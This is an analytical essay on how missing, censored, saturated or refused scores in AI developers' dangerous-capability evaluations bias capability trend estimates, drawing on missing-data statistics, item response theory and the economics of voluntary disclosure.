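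If scores are missing at random (MAR) and the score model and reporting model have distinct parameters, the missingness is "ignorable" for likelihood-based inference. Seaman and colleagues point out that ignorability is a property of the analyst's assumed model of reporting. An analyst who assumes MAR can therefore be consistent in ignoring the missing scores and still be wrong about how the developer actually reported scores.

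Confidence intervals need more care because they describe how a method would perform over many repetitions of the same process. The MAR condition therefore has to hold for the datasets that could have arisen as well as the one that did. For likelihood-based intervals, the analyst should also calculate precision from the observed data rather than with the textbook formula that averages over data that might have been observed. *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) argues that somewhat weaker conditions are enough when analysts calculate precision this way.

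Other methods can go wrong even when scores are MAR. Under the 60 per cent rule, a lucky run makes a model more likely to reach 60, so a series tends to end on a lucky score. Someone who collected only the series that stopped after release 3 would overestimate the typical score at that release, because all of those series ended at 60 per cent or more. Calculations that treat the pattern of reporting as fixed in this way are safe if scores are MCAR.

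### Why the scores cannot settle the question

Suppose 100 developers each have an earlier model that scored 60 per cent. For their next models, 48 publish a score of 80 per cent or less, 12 publish a score above 80, and 40 publish nothing. Two different explanations fit these counts exactly, and more data of the same kind would not show which is true.

| | MAR explanation | MNAR explanation |
|---|---|---|
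| Chance of publishing a score of 80% or less | 60% | 100% |
| Chance of publishing a score above 80% | 60% | 23% |
| Published, 80% or less | 48 | 48 |
| Published, above 80% | 12 | 12 |
| Unpublished, 80% or less | 32 | 0 |
| Unpublished, above 80% | 8 | 40 |

Under the MAR explanation, 20 of the 100 new models are above the threshold, compared with 52 under the MNAR explanation. The explanations differ only in the last two rows, which nobody outside the companies can see.

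*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is a MAR model that fits the data exactly as well. The proof splits the MNAR model into three parts: the distribution of reported scores within each pattern of reporting, the frequency of each pattern, and the distribution of unreported scores given the reported ones. The data can't test the last part, which comes entirely from the model's assumptions. The proof replaces that part with the distribution that MAR requires and keeps the other two, so the fit doesn't change.

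In the example, the MNAR model assumes that all 40 unpublished scores are above 80 per cent. Under the MAR model that replaces it, the unpublished scores have the same distribution as the published scores of developers with the same history. Of the 60 published scores, 48 are at or below 80 per cent, so the MAR model places four-fifths of the unpublished scores in that range too.

Statisticians have nonetheless run tests of MAR against MNAR. Molenberghs and colleagues cite tests by Diggle and Kenward, but explain that such a test is valid only if its MNAR model is correct. For example, an analyst might assume that the full set of scores follows a bell curve. If the published scores had hardly any upper tail, the test would suggest that high scores had been withheld. But the published scores could look the same because the full set was lopsided.

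The MAR counterpart usually falls outside the model families statisticians normally use, and an analyst may have good reason to find it implausible. That reason has to come from evidence other than the scores, such as what the developer has disclosed about its decisions.

### Classifying the documented reasons

If Anthropic omitted the saturated chemical and biological tests from the Claude Mythos Preview card because of Claude Opus 4.5's published scores, the omitted scores are missing at random (MAR) for the same reason as under the 60 per cent rule.

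The card gives some reason to doubt that the rule was so simple. Anthropic did not define a saturated score, and it kept a long virology task on which Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.91 out of 1 and Mythos Preview scored 0.94. Evidently, a high published score was not always enough for Anthropic to drop a test. The missing scores could still be MAR if whatever else Anthropic considered was public or unrelated to Mythos Preview's abilities, but readers can't check this.

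The missing scores on the bounded AI research tasks are more likely to be MNAR. If Mythos Preview is one of the "recent model generations" that these tasks no longer separated, Anthropic used the missing scores in deciding to omit them. Its explanation does at least suggest that those scores are close to earlier models' scores. Seaman and colleagues note that the theory extends to such "coarsened" data, where the analyst knows only a range that contains the value.

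OpenAI retired Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench as saturated without saying whether it had run them on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect published score on Capture the Flag was reason enough to drop that test, and if OpenAI dropped it for that reason, Astra's missing score is MAR. But if OpenAI ran the test on Astra and dropped it after seeing another near-perfect score, the missing score is MNAR. OpenAI also dropped two tests of resistance to prompt injection, which is the use of instructions in a text to hijack a model that reads it. It described these tests as "saturated by recent models", which also leaves unclear whether it had run them on Astra.

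MNAR does not imply bad faith. A developer that drops a test as uninformative after seeing a score of 99 per cent creates an MNAR gap, and so does one that hides an alarming result. An analyst who ignores the gap makes an error in both cases, but an honest explanation from the developer makes the error much easier to correct.

When a rule reduces reporting once an AI model passes a capability threshold, as Anthropic's current policy allows, whether a score is missing depends on the capability itself. Anthropic uses expert red teaming, human trials and staff experience, as well as test scores, to judge whether a model has passed. A capable model is likely to do well on the omitted test and is also likely to pass the threshold that leads to the omission, so the score and its omission are linked even if no one looked at that score. Statisticians call a statistical model with this structure a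 shared-parameter model. Molenberghs and colleagues describe the measurements and the missingness in such a model as independent only once the shared unobserved quantity, here the capability, is fixed.

If a developer announces that a model has passed the threshold, an analyst can use the announcement as observed data to predict the missing score. Accounting for the announcement can weaken the link between the missing score and the decision to omit it. The scores are then missing at random (MAR) only if that decision depended on nothing else about the model's capability. The announcement does not reduce bias from missing scores if the analyst fits a line to test scores alone.

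Scores dropped because of a faulty test can fall into any of the three classes. If a reviewer finds a broken question while checking the test, the omission is unrelated to the new model's score. But people tend to look harder for faults when a result surprises them. If a surprising score prompted the review, the missing scores are MNAR even though the fault is real.

| Reason for the gap | What the decision depended on | Class |
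|---|---|---|
| Staff or outside testers ran out of time | Their schedule | MCAR, if the model's capability did not cause the delay |
| An earlier model's published score was saturated | Published scores | MAR |
| A replacement was ready before the new model existed | Progress on the replacement | MCAR or MAR |
| Routine checks found a fault | The test itself | MCAR or MAR |
| An odd new score led to the discovery of a fault | The missing score | MNAR |
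| The new model's own score was saturated | The missing score | MNAR |
| The new score was unwelcome | The missing score | MNAR |
| The developer reports less once a model passes a threshold | The capability behind the missing score | MNAR, unless published information accounts for it |

A score missing because testers ran out of time can be ignored only if the shortage was unrelated to the model's capability. A more capable model may need more time for red teaming or longer runs on hard tasks, which leaves less time for other evaluations. According to Anthropic, outside testers who gave Mythos Preview automated AI research tasks were severely short of time. On cyber tests, the model's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit.

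### The order of testing and deciding

Missing scores with the same stated reason can belong to different classes, depending on whether the developer decided to drop the test before or after first running it on any version of the new model. An outsider would need to know both dates to classify a missing score. If the decision came first, it cannot have been a reaction to the score.

The words "any version" matter because developers test models throughout training. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots (copies saved at different points in training) of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score. A developer could therefore drop a test before evaluating the finished model but after seeing the scores of several snapshots.

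Deciding to drop a test before running it doesn't guarantee that its missing score can be ignored. Anthropic had early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and it opened a version for internal use on 24 February, six weeks before it published the system card. Staff choosing tests for the card in March could have guessed many of the scores without running anything. The scores are missing at random (MAR) only if the information used to make the decision doesn't help predict them beyond what readers can already see.

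OpenAI gave part of such a timeline for its two retired biology tests. It wrote that work on replacements had begun before it tested GPT-6 Astra. It also said that limitations it found by reading transcripts, including the hint in the protein-binding test, contributed to its decision. So evidence from models under test played some part, but OpenAI did not say when that evidence dates from.

This makes no difference for Astra, because OpenAI published its scores on both tests. The missing scores begin with later models. Announcing a retirement alongside a final score is close to the ideal timing, since a developer usually can't react to the results of a model it hasn't tested yet. But GPT-6 Sol followed within three weeks, so OpenAI may already have had a version of it when it announced the retirement.

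After Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench, Anthropic similarly wrote that it was considering whether to keep reporting such hacking challenges for future models. If it stops because of that published result, the later scores will be missing at random (MAR).

It also helps if the developer committed to a rule in advance and applied it to every test. Outsiders can partly check this. If a developer claims to retire tests once its models score 60 per cent but still reports others on which they score 85, the rule can't fully explain why it dropped a test. This check doesn't conflict with the theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues, because it uses evidence about how the developer treated other tests. But the check can't rule out that the developer made an exception for one unwelcome score.

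### Ignorable gaps and wrong trends

Even if an analyst could prove that the scores were MAR, the prediction for release 4 might be badly wrong. MAR lets the analyst leave out the reporting process, but it is not evidence that the scores follow a straight line in logits.

Missing-data methods were developed largely for settings such as clinical trials, where analysts have more data to work with. When a patient drops out, others with the same history usually stay, and MAR lets the analyst predict the missing measurements from theirs. Molenberghs and colleagues give the example of a third measurement missing for people who left after one or two. The analyst takes its distribution, given the first two measurements, from everyone who stayed for three or more. The constructed series has no equivalent group because no release after release 3 has a score, so the missing scores can be predicted only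 from the straight line.

Suppose the slope changes after release 3. The table's two upward bends use the smallest and largest slope ratios in Anthropic's capability index. That index uses a different scale, so the bends are only illustrative. Each row follows the same fitted line up to release 3 and fits the reported scores equally well.

| Slope after release 3 | Release 4 | Release 5 | Reaches 80% at |
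|---|---|---|---|
| Half as steep | 66.8% | 73.1% | Release 6.3 |
| Unchanged | 73.1% | 83.1% | Release 4.65 |
| 1.86 times as steep | 81.9% | 93.2% | Release 3.9 |
| 4.3 times as steep | 95.1% | 99.6% | Release 3.4 |

A lack of staff time could explain the missing scores under any of these trends, and the scores would then be MCAR in every row. With the smallest of Anthropic's ratios, release 4 is above the threshold. If the slope halves, neither release reaches it. The assumed slope therefore affects the conclusion as much as whether a score is missing for an innocent reason or was withheld.

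The 60 per cent rule makes this problem permanent. A developer that follows it publishes at most one score of 60 per cent or more on each test, so its series can never show how scores change between 60 per cent and the 80 per cent threshold. The rule satisfies MAR exactly, but it removes the data an analyst would need to check the line.

Tests are also most likely to saturate when models are improving quickly, which is when a slope fitted to older models is least reliable. Anthropic reported the upward bend in its index in the same system card that omitted the biology tests Opus 4.5 had saturated. Its explanation for the omission may well be accurate, and the scores may well be MAR, but a line fitted to the older models would still have missed any similar bend in biology.

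## Saturated and replaced evaluations

If a developer drops a test because earlier models had nearly reached the maximum, a newer model's missing score is probably high. Statisticians call a score censored when they know only that it lies above or below some value. An analyst can include a censored score in a trend without inventing an exact number for it.

### Scores known only to be high

The usual method is the Tobit model, which takes its name from the economist James Tobin. It assumes that scores, in logits, scatter around a line a + b × t with standard deviation σ, where t is the release number. A reported score contributes the probability density at its exact value to the likelihood. A score that is at least c contributes the whole probability of landing at c or above. Multiplying the contributions gives

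L(a, b, σ) = ∏ f(zᵢ | a, b, σ) × ∏ [1 − Φ((c − a − b tⱼ)/σ)]

The first product is over the reported scores zᵢ, where f is the normal density around the line. The second product is over the censored scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Treating a ceiling score as an ordinary one makes a trend look too flat. Suppose a marking fault stops any model from scoring above 60 per cent on the constructed test, and the developer reports 60 per cent for releases 4 and 5. Without the fault, these releases would have scored 73 and 83 per cent, as the line predicts. The table shows how the fit depends on what the analyst does with the two reported scores, with σ again set at 0.3 logits.

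| Treatment of releases 4 and 5 | Slope (logits per release) | Reaches 80% at |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.597 | Release 4.65 |
| Entered as exactly 60% | 0.377 | Release 6.70 |
| Entered as at least 60% (Tobit) | 0.605 | Release 4.60 |

Entering the scores as exactly 60 cuts the slope by more than a third and delays the forecast by two releases. The Tobit fit avoids that mistake but is hardly better than leaving the scores out, because the line through the first four scores already puts both releases well above 60. A lower bound changes the trend much only if it is close to or above the line's prediction. For example, if the developer disclosed only that release 4 scored at least 80 per cent, and nothing about release 5, the slope would rise to 0.72 and the line would reach the threshold at release 4.0.

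An analyst needs a reason to claim that a new model would do at least as well on a dropped test as the last model tested. If the developer ran the test on the new model and reported a score near the maximum, that report is enough. If the developer dropped the test because of an older model's score and never ran it again, that decision is not evidence about the new model. The analyst then has to assume that later models never score lower than earlier ones.

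### Do later models ever score lower?

Anthropic's summary says Claude Mythos Preview did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on at least one biology test, SecureBio's DNA synthesis screening test. This test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past the checks that gene synthesis companies run on orders. However, Anthropic's detailed results describe Mythos Preview as similar to Opus 4.6, and able to meet either requirement but not both reliably.

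If Anthropic had dropped this test after Opus 4.6, an analyst who assumed Mythos Preview would do at least as well would probably have been wrong. Refusals are unlikely to explain the weaker result, because Anthropic reported the best score from several snapshots, including versions without the usual safeguards.

Opus 4.6 also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on three of the six automated AI research tasks for which Anthropic published scores. On the compiler-writing task, the score fell from 69.37 to 65.83 per cent. Mythos Preview then beat both models on all six tasks under standard conditions. So the assumption that a newer model scores at least as high as an older one fails quite often between neighbouring releases but looks safer across a large jump in capability.

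It is also safer for tests that really are saturated. A model that scores 97 per cent can do nearly all the tasks, and its successor would have to lose skills to score 80. The screening test was not saturated, since no model had reliably met both requirements.

An analyst can allow for small declines by setting the bound a little below the last score. In the constructed series, lowering the bound from 60 to 55 per cent reduces the slope only from 0.605 to 0.599. The bound should apply only to a successor that is meant to be more capable, since developers also release smaller and cheaper models.

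### What "saturated" means

Saturation has no agreed definition. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) proposes calling a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, the paper calls the benchmark "stagnated", because a better model might still pull ahead. A benchmark on which models match human experts is not necessarily saturated, since models can keep improving past that level. The paper found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it studied were saturated.

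Only saturation in this sense justifies treating the last score as near the ceiling. On a stagnated test, the best score may be well below the ceiling, and the next model could score about the same or 30 points higher.

OpenAI may retire TroubleshootingBench because it seems to be approaching saturation. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44 per cent, well above the threshold of 36.4 per cent, which is the score of the expert at the 80th percentile. The test is saturated in the sense that it can no longer show that a model is weaker than experts, but the published figures don't suggest that models are close to the highest achievable score, unless many of the questions are impossible to answer correctly.

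The first of Akhtar and colleagues' conditions is easier to meet. If the 156 questions were independent, the standard error of a score of 48 per cent would be about four percentage points, and two models would need to differ by about 11 points for an analyst to tell them apart confidently. The true error is probably larger because the questions come in groups of three about the same protocol. OpenAI may be right that the test no longer separates its recent models, but that would make the test stagnated.

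Akhtar and colleagues also turn their definition into an index from 0 to 1. It equals exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, divided by the standard error of that gap. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. On a test with 156 questions, this makes the standard error about three and a half times as large. If the best model scored 48 per cent and the fifth best scored 38, the index would be about 0.77, which they class as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be about 0.04, which they class as low.

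When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18 per cent of the benchmarks remained in the same category. They also use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so readers cannot tell from the index whether a test is saturated or scores on it have stagnated.

Anthropic uses "saturated" even more loosely. It described its AI research tasks as saturated because Mythos Preview had passed the capability levels they were meant to rule out, but some of those tasks have no maximum score. In one, a model has to make the training of a language model run faster. Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of 52 times, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6. Evaluators could therefore still use the task to compare the two models, though they could no longer use it to rule out the capability level of concern.

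### Refusals as missing answers

OpenAI's other candidate for retirement, the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, is harder to judge because GPT-6 Astra avoided about 16 of the 60 questions.

Each refusal is a missing score for one question, because it doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Counting refusals as failures assumes that the model knew none of the answers, and counting them as successes assumes that it knew them all. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which in effect assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. The table applies all three methods to the four tests that OpenAI uses for the High level. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

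| Test | Threshold | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% |

Only the tacit knowledge result depends on how refusals are handled. Leaving them out puts the model above the threshold, but this assumes the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. That is doubtful because models refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those may also be the hardest. An analyst who doesn't want to choose a method can treat the score as interval-censored, meaning it is known only to lie between 63.33 and 90.00. The likelihood then uses the probability that the trend line and its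 scatter assign to that range. Since the range includes the threshold, we can't tell from this test whether the model crossed it.

Refusals can also create a false trend. Suppose two successive models would each answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly, but the second refuses a random quarter of them. The score falls from 80 to 60 per cent if refusals count as failures and rises to 85 per cent if they count as successes, even though the models are equally capable. OpenAI reported that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributed most of the very large jumps in scores to its safety training.

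Technical failures raise the same problem. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive skills, treats empty and cut-off answers as missing. One setting of GPT-5.4 failed on 2.3 per cent of attempts, enough to put its raw average below that of a setting with less reasoning effort. Treating the failures as missing reversed the order. That treatment is reasonable if infrastructure problems caused the failures. But failures are more common on hard prompts with long reasoning, so the method also has to account for the difficulty of each prompt.

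### Ceilings below 100 per cent

A test can be saturated at a score well below 100 per cent if some of its questions are faulty. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, adjusts two cybersecurity benchmarks for this. In CyberGym, models must reproduce known software flaws from short descriptions, but about 5 per cent of the descriptions are too vague. In ExploitGym, models must turn flaws into attacks that run the attacker's own code, which its creators estimated is possible for only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws.

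Epoch AI therefore set the ceilings at 95 and 65 per cent and divided the scores by them. Mythos Preview's 83 per cent on CyberGym becomes 87 per cent of the attainable score. Epoch AI suspects that even 87 per cent is too low and that CyberGym is essentially saturated, because the benchmark's prompt does not make clear that models must use the flaw described.

In the constructed series, the scores of 20, 31, 45 and 60 per cent follow a nearly straight line in logits if the ceiling is 100 per cent. With a ceiling of 95, the line is still nearly straight, with steps of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64 between releases. With a ceiling of 65, the steps become 0.72, 0.90 and 1.67, and progress appears to accelerate sharply. No model could reach the 80 per cent threshold under that ceiling, however dangerous it was. An analyst who uses a Tobit model therefore needs to know how many questions are answerable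 before deciding which scores are at the ceiling.

Benchmark ceilings have already misled people comparing real models. When Mythos Preview came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many of their shared cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes this partly to benchmarks close to saturation and partly to confusion with a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview. After harder benchmarks appeared, Epoch AI estimated that the released version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

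### Harder replacements and flat averages

Developers usually replace saturated tests with ones that current models fail. For example, OpenAI built its current benchmarks for handling harmful requests from cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. This helps developers find remaining weaknesses, but it makes an average of the reported scores almost useless for measuring progress.

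Suppose capability rises by one logit with each of three releases, A, B and C. Each system card reports three tests. After each release, the developer drops the easiest test and adds a test one logit harder than the current hardest. Brackets mark scores the developer no longer reports.

| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 73% | (88%) | (95%) |
| Test 2 | 50% | 73% | (88%) |
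| Test 3 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Test 4 | | 27% | 50% |
| Test 5 | | | 27% |
| Average of reported scores | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average stays at 50 per cent, although scores rise by 23 points on every test that appears in two successive cards. If the developer had kept the first three tests, the average would have risen from 50 to 70 to 85. If new tests get harder faster than models improve, the reported average falls. Readers can avoid this error by comparing only the tests that appear in both cards.

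A replacement can also be saturated from the start. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which OpenAI had newly adopted. The benchmark has 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets five attempts at each flaw and receives full credit if any attempt runs code of the model's choosing, which makes the maximum score easier to reach.

A perfect score would normally be a lower bound on skill, but not if the model remembered some of the answers, as OpenAI suspects. Astra's 31.5 per cent on the version with newer flaws is better evidence of what it can do without remembering answers. The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much memory inflated the first. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking the newer version, so memory alone doesn't explain its skill.

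### What overlap makes possible

If at least one model has taken both the old test and its replacement, an analyst can estimate how much harder the replacement is. Suppose the developer in the constructed series introduces a new test at release 4 and also runs it on release 3. Release 3 scores 30 per cent on the new test and 60 per cent on the old one. In logits, these scores are −0.847 and 0.405, so the new test is harder by 1.253 logits. Release 4 scores 44 per cent on the new test, or −0.241 logits. Adding 1.253 gives 1.012, which converts to about 73 per cent on the old test.

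Without release 3's score on the new test, a reader would know only that release 3 scored 60 per cent on the old test and release 4 scored 44 per cent on the new one. The reader couldn't tell whether the score dropped because the model was weaker or because the test was harder.

One shared model is still a weak basis for the conversion, because the analyst has to assume that a gain in capability moves both scores by the same number of logits. If the new test's score moves only half as far as the old test's, the same 44 per cent corresponds to 83 per cent on the old test, which is above the threshold. If it moves one and a half times as far, the 44 per cent corresponds to 69 per cent. A second shared model lets the analyst estimate this difference, and more models let them check how reliable the estimate is.

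A developer can easily create overlap while it still has both tests running, as OpenAI did when it published final scores on its two retired biological design tests alongside results on their replacements. An outsider's score on the old test can serve the same purpose. But the two tests also need to measure roughly the same skill. A model scored on both can link a test of software attacks to a harder one, but using a shared model to link software attacks to virology would produce a number with little meaning.

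### One scale for many tests

Item response theory extends this calculation to many models and tests at once. Psychologists developed it to compare people who had answered different exam questions. In its usual form, it gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks:

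score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues use one benchmark to set both.

The table of results can be missing many scores, as long as shared models and benchmarks connect its parts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete table would have. The method leaves out models with three or fewer scores, because they do little to connect the benchmarks.

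The fit uses only the cells that contain scores. This is reasonable if, given the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, the chance that a score is missing does not depend on the score itself. Under this condition, skipping easy tests for strong models is harmless. But suppose a model's general capability implies a score of 60 per cent in virology, and its developer withholds the result because it was 85 per cent. The fit would still predict about 60 per cent, which is about 25 points too low.

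Models do have uneven skills of this kind. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one about working out where images were taken. A single capability number is therefore a weak basis for filling in a missing biology score. The difficulty of new tests is also uncertain. Few models have done well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard these tests are.

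Ho and colleagues tested how well the method detects a sudden acceleration by simulating 600 models and 30 benchmarks. They gave each model a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5 and 95 per cent. On average, the method reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of the simulations without one, even though *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does not simulate developers who drop a test because of an unexpected result.

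Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, came closer to that case. They simulated the answers of 1,000 models to 1,000 questions and removed some of the answers in three ways, which they labelled MCAR, MAR and MNAR. They ran each simulation 50 times and compared their estimation method with existing software.

The MCAR simulations deleted answers at random, up to 80 per cent of the table. All but one of the methods gave similar estimates, which became less accurate as more answers were deleted. In the MAR simulations, answers further down or to the right in the table were more likely to be missing, and the results were similar. However, the simulated models and questions were in random order, so an answer's position was unrelated to the scores. By the definitions used here, these gaps are also MCAR, so the similar results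 are not surprising.

To simulate data missing not at random (MNAR), Qu and colleagues chose questions at random and hid every wrong answer to them, leaving only correct answers visible. A standard package, mirt, produced no estimates, while their own method ranked the models in nearly the right order and ran fastest.

This is encouraging for leaderboards, but a capability trend depends on the distances between models as well as their order. If the true capabilities of three releases are 1, 2 and 4, estimates of 1, 2 and 3 would preserve the order but miss the acceleration. Hiding wrong answers also differs from dropping a whole test or withholding a high score. A thousand models also provide far more information for filling the gaps than one developer's six releases.

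### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the *Rosetta Stone* method to public data. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and tests connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that its figures can't be compared directly with the public index.

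Because few of the benchmarks are hard enough for Mythos Preview, its estimated capability has wide error bars. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. This shows how much the estimate would vary if tests went missing completely at random, but not how it would change if Anthropic lost the tests on which its newest models did unusually well or badly.

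Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. A different reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker, and Anthropic acknowledges "a selection effect" from using the tests it regularly tracks. When it removed groups of benchmarks and models to check the result, the change in slope stayed relatively stable.

Anthropic's slope ratios of 1.86 to 4.3 come from placing the break in the trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The *Rosetta Stone* study used a ratio of two as the standard for detecting an acceleration in its simulations. Anthropic's lowest ratio would fall below that standard and its highest is more than double it, so whether the trend counts as an acceleration depends on where the break is placed.

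The trend line also leaves out any model that did not improve on the best earlier one. This suits a study of the most capable models, but the series can never show a decline. If the estimates are noisy, this rule is also more likely to include models whose estimates are too high by chance. With so few points, one overestimate at the end could make the recent slope much steeper.

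## What an unexplained omission reveals

Some readers treat a missing score as an admission of a bad result, reasoning that the developer would have published a reassuring one. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when this reasoning is sound, using the example of sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Applied to system cards, the reasoning assumes that the developer knows the score and can freely publish it in a form readers can trust, that readers draw the right conclusion from silence, and that everyone agrees on which results are bad.

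### Why silence would mean bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a merchant selling boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the merchant knows how many are inside. He can stay silent or be vague, for example by saying "at least three", but he can't lie because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, since a merchant with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. So his best choice is to state the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never see the buyer again, and so has the most to gain from misleading people.

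A developer that wants its model to look safe has a reason to publish low scores on dangerous capability evaluations. Suppose readers of the constructed series know only that release 4 scored between 50 and 90 per cent, with every value equally likely. If they assumed that an unpublished score was the average, 70 per cent, a developer with a lower score would do better to publish it. Only scores above 70 would then go unpublished, so readers would raise their estimate to 80. Developers with scores between 70 and 80 would now publish too, and the estimate would rise to 85. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until readers assume that an unpublished score is 90 per cent.

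Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data, who can report them precisely, vaguely or not at all but can't misreport them. Let x be the data and r(x) the report he chooses to make. He could always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves buyers with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would:

buyers' estimate after r(x) ≥ buyers' estimate after x

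Buyers who understand the salesman's strategy are right on average, so the two sides must have the same average over all possible data. If the left side were higher for some data, it would have to be lower for other data, which the salesman would not allow. The two sides are therefore always equal, and he conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

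This proof assumes that buyers can detect when the salesman is withholding information. In Milgrom's words, they can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of system cards usually can't verify that the developer has reported everything it knows.

### A developer with no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information, so they can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

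Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer never ran the test on release 4, whatever the model would have scored. If no score is published, readers then estimate that the model would score about 73 per cent. A developer that did run the test therefore publishes any score below 73 per cent and withholds any above it. About 29 per cent of developers that publish no score are withholding one. If the chance that the test was never run falls to 10 per cent, readers' estimate rises to about 80 per cent.

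A missing score is more suspicious for a quick automated test than for a human trial that takes months, because the developer is more likely to have run the automated test. It is also more suspicious if the developer ran the test on every earlier release.

A developer can also run a test and learn nothing useful from it. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones. Buyers can't distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one, so they overestimate the quality of bad products. A developer could hide a bad evaluation result in the same way, because a missing score could also mean that technical failures cut the evaluation short or that the model refused many of the tasks.

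### When publishing has a cost

In a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, managers always have information but pay a cost to disclose it. Zhu's lecture slides on the model describe this cost as the harm done when competitors, shareholders or employees can use the information. So investors don't know whether a silent manager has bad news or fairly good news that isn't worth the cost of disclosing. The higher the cost, the better the news must be before a manager discloses it, according to the summary in *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001).

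In the example of release 4, if publishing harms the developer as much as being judged five points more dangerous, the developer withholds scores above 80 per cent, and readers should take a missing score to mean 85. If the harm equals ten points, the developer withholds scores above 70, and readers should take a missing score to mean 80. At 20 points or more, the developer never publishes, and readers learn nothing from a missing score.

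In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure does not depend on what the information is. For dangerous capabilities, the harm from disclosure often does, because criminals can copy more from a detailed account of a successful attack than from an account of a failure. Even a developer with no wish to mislead might therefore withhold more details about a more capable model. But this is a much better reason to leave out prompts and transcripts than to leave out a score, since nobody can learn how to make a virus from a percentage on a virology test.

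Readers' limited attention also restricts what a developer can report. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports his most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that each omitted result is no better than the worst one reported. So omission is still a bad sign, but it doesn't reveal how bad the omitted result was. This reasoning applies to data that are comparable with one another, but dangerous capability evaluations differ in difficulty and have different thresholds, so a reader can't use the worst score on one test as a bound for another.

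### Readers who infer too little

Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information.

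Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. This suggests that senders withheld information partly because they correctly expected receivers to be lenient.

If readers assume that a missing score for release 4 is 75 per cent, a developer that knows this will withhold every score above 75. In the original example, where scores are spread evenly between 50 and 90 and the developer always has a result, the withheld scores would average 82.5 per cent. That is 7.5 points higher than readers assume and above the 80 per cent threshold.

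Readers of system cards may well make the same mistake as the receivers in the experiment, because they rarely find out what an omitted score was and so can't learn from misreading earlier omissions. But specialists who follow system cards closely may be more suspicious than participants in a laboratory game, and they could make the opposite mistake and treat routine omissions as bad news.

### Which result is the bad one?

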